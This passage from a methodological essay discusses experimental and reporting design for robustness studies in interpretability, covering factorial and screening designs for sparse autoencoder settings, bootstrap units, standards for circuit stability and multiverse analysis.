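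A replicated factorial could drop the third width and cross the remaining two with three sparsity levels, using five seeds for each combination. The average effect of width then has a standard error of 0.018. The difference between width's effects at two sparsity levels has a standard error of 0.045, which is small compared with the difference of 0.36 in the invented example. The factorial also estimates width's effect at the default sparsity level nearly as well as the sweep does, comparing five SAEs with five others for a standard error of 0.032.

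A screening design could cover seven training settings at two levels each, for example width, sparsity level, SAE variant, amount of data, learning rate, decoder initialisation and the remedy for dead features. The resolution IV fraction takes 16 trainings and estimates each main effect with a standard error of 0.025. The 21 two-factor interactions fall into seven groups of three, and the analyst can estimate only the sum within each group. Twelve of the remaining 14 trainings could cross the two most important settings with three seeds per combination, and the last two could replace failed runs.

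| Design | Trainings | Best suited to |
|---|---|---|
| Sweep | 5 configurations × 6 seeds | Whether one change from the default alters the explanation |
| Factorial | 6 configurations × 5 seeds | Whether the explanation survives combinations of two settings |
| Screening and follow-up | 16 single runs, then 4 configurations × 3 seeds | Which of many settings need attention |

For an analyst who already knows that width and sparsity are the main concerns, the factorial is the best use of the budget. Screening is useful because few analysts know this. Training length had a very large effect in Lim and colleagues' experiments, and a grid of width and sparsity would not have revealed it. The follow-up is essential because a setting can enter the top two by chance.

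### What to report

A report should list the levels of each factor and give a reason for each level. Mahale cites a published implementation for every level, which is a good minimum because it makes it harder to bias the result with extreme or near-identical levels. For ready-made SAEs, the reason may be that the supplier offered no other levels. Méloux and colleagues add that a report must disclose when a mechanism appears only under particular settings. They also recommend varying the intervention. When they corrupted GPT-2 small's inputs with noise, the relative spread of the overlaps peaked at an amplitude of about 0.2, and a study at any single amplitude would have missed this peak.

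The analyst should also state which random choices the seeds fixed. When reporting the number of runs, the analyst should count only independent trainings or discovery runs, and give the number of outcomes separately.

Each interval should be reported with its unit of resampling. Krishnamachari advises bootstrapping whole runs instead of the observations inside them. In the split-plot example, this would mean resampling whole SAEs, each with all eight of its outcomes. He also warns that percentile bootstrap intervals become too narrow with fewer than about eight units. Five seeds per configuration are too few, so an interval based on the error pooled over all 30 SAEs is preferable.

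Mahale computes his intervals by resampling specifications, which is better than resampling pairs of specifications. But each discovery run supplied 12 specifications, one for each combination of metric and threshold, and these share the same edge scores. Resampling discovery runs would account for this dependence and would probably give wider intervals. The conclusion would hardly change, because his flip rate of 0.73 is far above his threshold of 0.20.

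A non-significant test is not enough to show that a setting makes no difference, because the study may have been too small to detect one. Krishnamachari recommends choosing a margin in advance and checking whether the whole confidence interval lies inside it. Suppose the analyst decides that changes in overlap of up to 0.05 don't matter. With the factorial above, the 95% interval for width extends about 0.038 either side of the estimate, so the analyst can claim robustness only if the estimated effect is within 0.012 of zero. Many published claims of robustness would probably fail this test, because few sweeps include enough seeds.

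The report should also include failed runs, broken down by factor level. Mahale's most common conclusion accounts for 41% of the specifications that produced a circuit but only 20% of all 15,840. A reader who saw only the first figure would not know that most specifications led to no conclusion. His results also show why a report needs to give results for each explanation size as well as pooled results.

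### Two proposed standards

The bar that Méloux and colleagues tentatively suggest for a stable circuit is a mean overlap above 0.8 across at least 100 bootstrap resamples of the prompts. They also ask researchers to report the variation in the circuit's error rate. Mahale proposes a standard for evidence that companies would file with regulators. Let $\pi^*$ be the share of specifications that lead to the most common conclusion. The evidence is acceptable at tolerance $\alpha$ if

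$$\pi^* \ge 1-\alpha$$

The tolerances considered were 5%, 10% and 20%. The person filing the claim must list the defensible settings with citations, publish the code that turns a circuit into a conclusion, and report $\pi^*$, the flip rate and the discarded specifications.

The first standard requires a circuit's parts to stay the same when the prompts change and the settings stay fixed, while the second requires the conclusion to hold when the settings change. A pipeline can easily meet only one of them. It may return the same circuit from every resample but a very different circuit when the substitute value changes. A vague enough conclusion can also hold across specifications whose circuits share no edges.

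The number of edges that can differ at an overlap of 0.8 also depends on circuit size. Two circuits of equal size must share at least 89% of their edges to reach it, so if they have eight edges or fewer, swapping a single edge takes them below it. Méloux and colleagues' circuits for indirect objects on Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct had between 3 and 12 edges. A fairer criterion would correct for chance and size, or give more weight to edges with large effects. The minimum of 100 resamples makes the estimate of the mean more precise but adds no new prompts, so a study could meet it with a very small dataset.

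Mahale's standard is more lenient than it looks. His premise is that an audit is worth commissioning because two auditors would reach the same conclusion. But if 80% of specifications agree, two auditors who pick specifications at random will disagree 32% to 36% of the time, depending on how the other 20% divide. Keeping disagreement to about 10% requires a $\pi^*$ of 0.95.

The company that files the claim chooses which specifications to list, so it can pad the list to help the evidence pass. If seven of ten specifications agree, the evidence fails at every tolerance Mahale considered. Adding ten slight variants of the agreeing ones raises the share to 17 of 20, or 85%, and the evidence passes at a 20% tolerance. Requiring a citation for each level makes this harder, but a regulator who wanted to use the standard would need to set the list independently.

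### Which specifications should count

Mahale's grid is a *multiverse analysis*, in which researchers run every defensible combination of choices and report all the results. Steegen, Tuerlinckx and colleagues proposed the method for psychology in *Increasing Transparency Through a Multiverse Analysis* (2016). Psychologists were worried that researchers could try several ways of processing their data and publish the one that gave a significant result.

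Simonsohn, Simmons and Nelson (2020) developed a related method in *Specification Curve Analysis*. They sort the specifications by result and plot them in order, with a panel underneath that marks the choices behind each one. If one choice drives the result, its marks cluster at one end. Mahale adapts the plot to conclusions. These have no natural order, so he sorts them by frequency. His lower panel has a solid band for comprehensiveness, the metric that nearly always produced a circuit, while the marks for the seeds show no pattern.

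In *A Traveler's Guide to the Multiverse*, Del Giudice and Gangestad (2021) object that multiverse analyses often treat unequal choices as equal. They distinguish choices between interchangeable options from choices where one option is better justified or the options answer different questions. Only choices between interchangeable options belong in a single multiverse. When researchers cross several inferior options, the combinations multiply, and a sound result may look fragile because poor specifications outnumber good ones.

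The choice of weights can greatly change how often analysts disagree. Suppose two well-justified substitute values lead to the same conclusion, and a third that few experts would defend leads to another. If two analysts each choose a value at random with equal weights, they disagree 44% of the time. With weights of 45%, 45% and 10%, they disagree 18% of the time on the same circuits.

Defenders of the multiverse can reply that weights give analysts one more choice they could adjust after seeing the results. Mahale's protocol avoids this problem because it doesn't require a regulator to decide which option is right. He also took every level from published code, so each had at least one competent user, which is a reasonable answer to the charge that he invented bad options. But publication doesn't show that the options are equally good, because software libraries can include methods for completeness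 or historical comparison. Some of his options also change the question being studied.

Equal weighting can also hide instability, as the example with ten added variants showed. Mahale's flip rate is not necessarily a lower bound for the field's full set of defensible choices, although he describes it as one because his library omits at least one accepted way of disabling components. If the omitted method mostly led to the most common conclusion, including it would lower the flip rate.

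The objection is much stronger against a single summary number than against the full set of results. Readers who distrust an option can remove it from a specification curve or a public table of results and recalculate. An analyst can make this easier by choosing two sets of specifications before the main run, one with every published option and one restricted to options that experts consider interchangeable for the stated question. If the conclusion is unstable even in the restricted set, unequal weighting can't explain the instability. Nobody has published that comparison for Mahale's data, though his stored results should be enough to make it.
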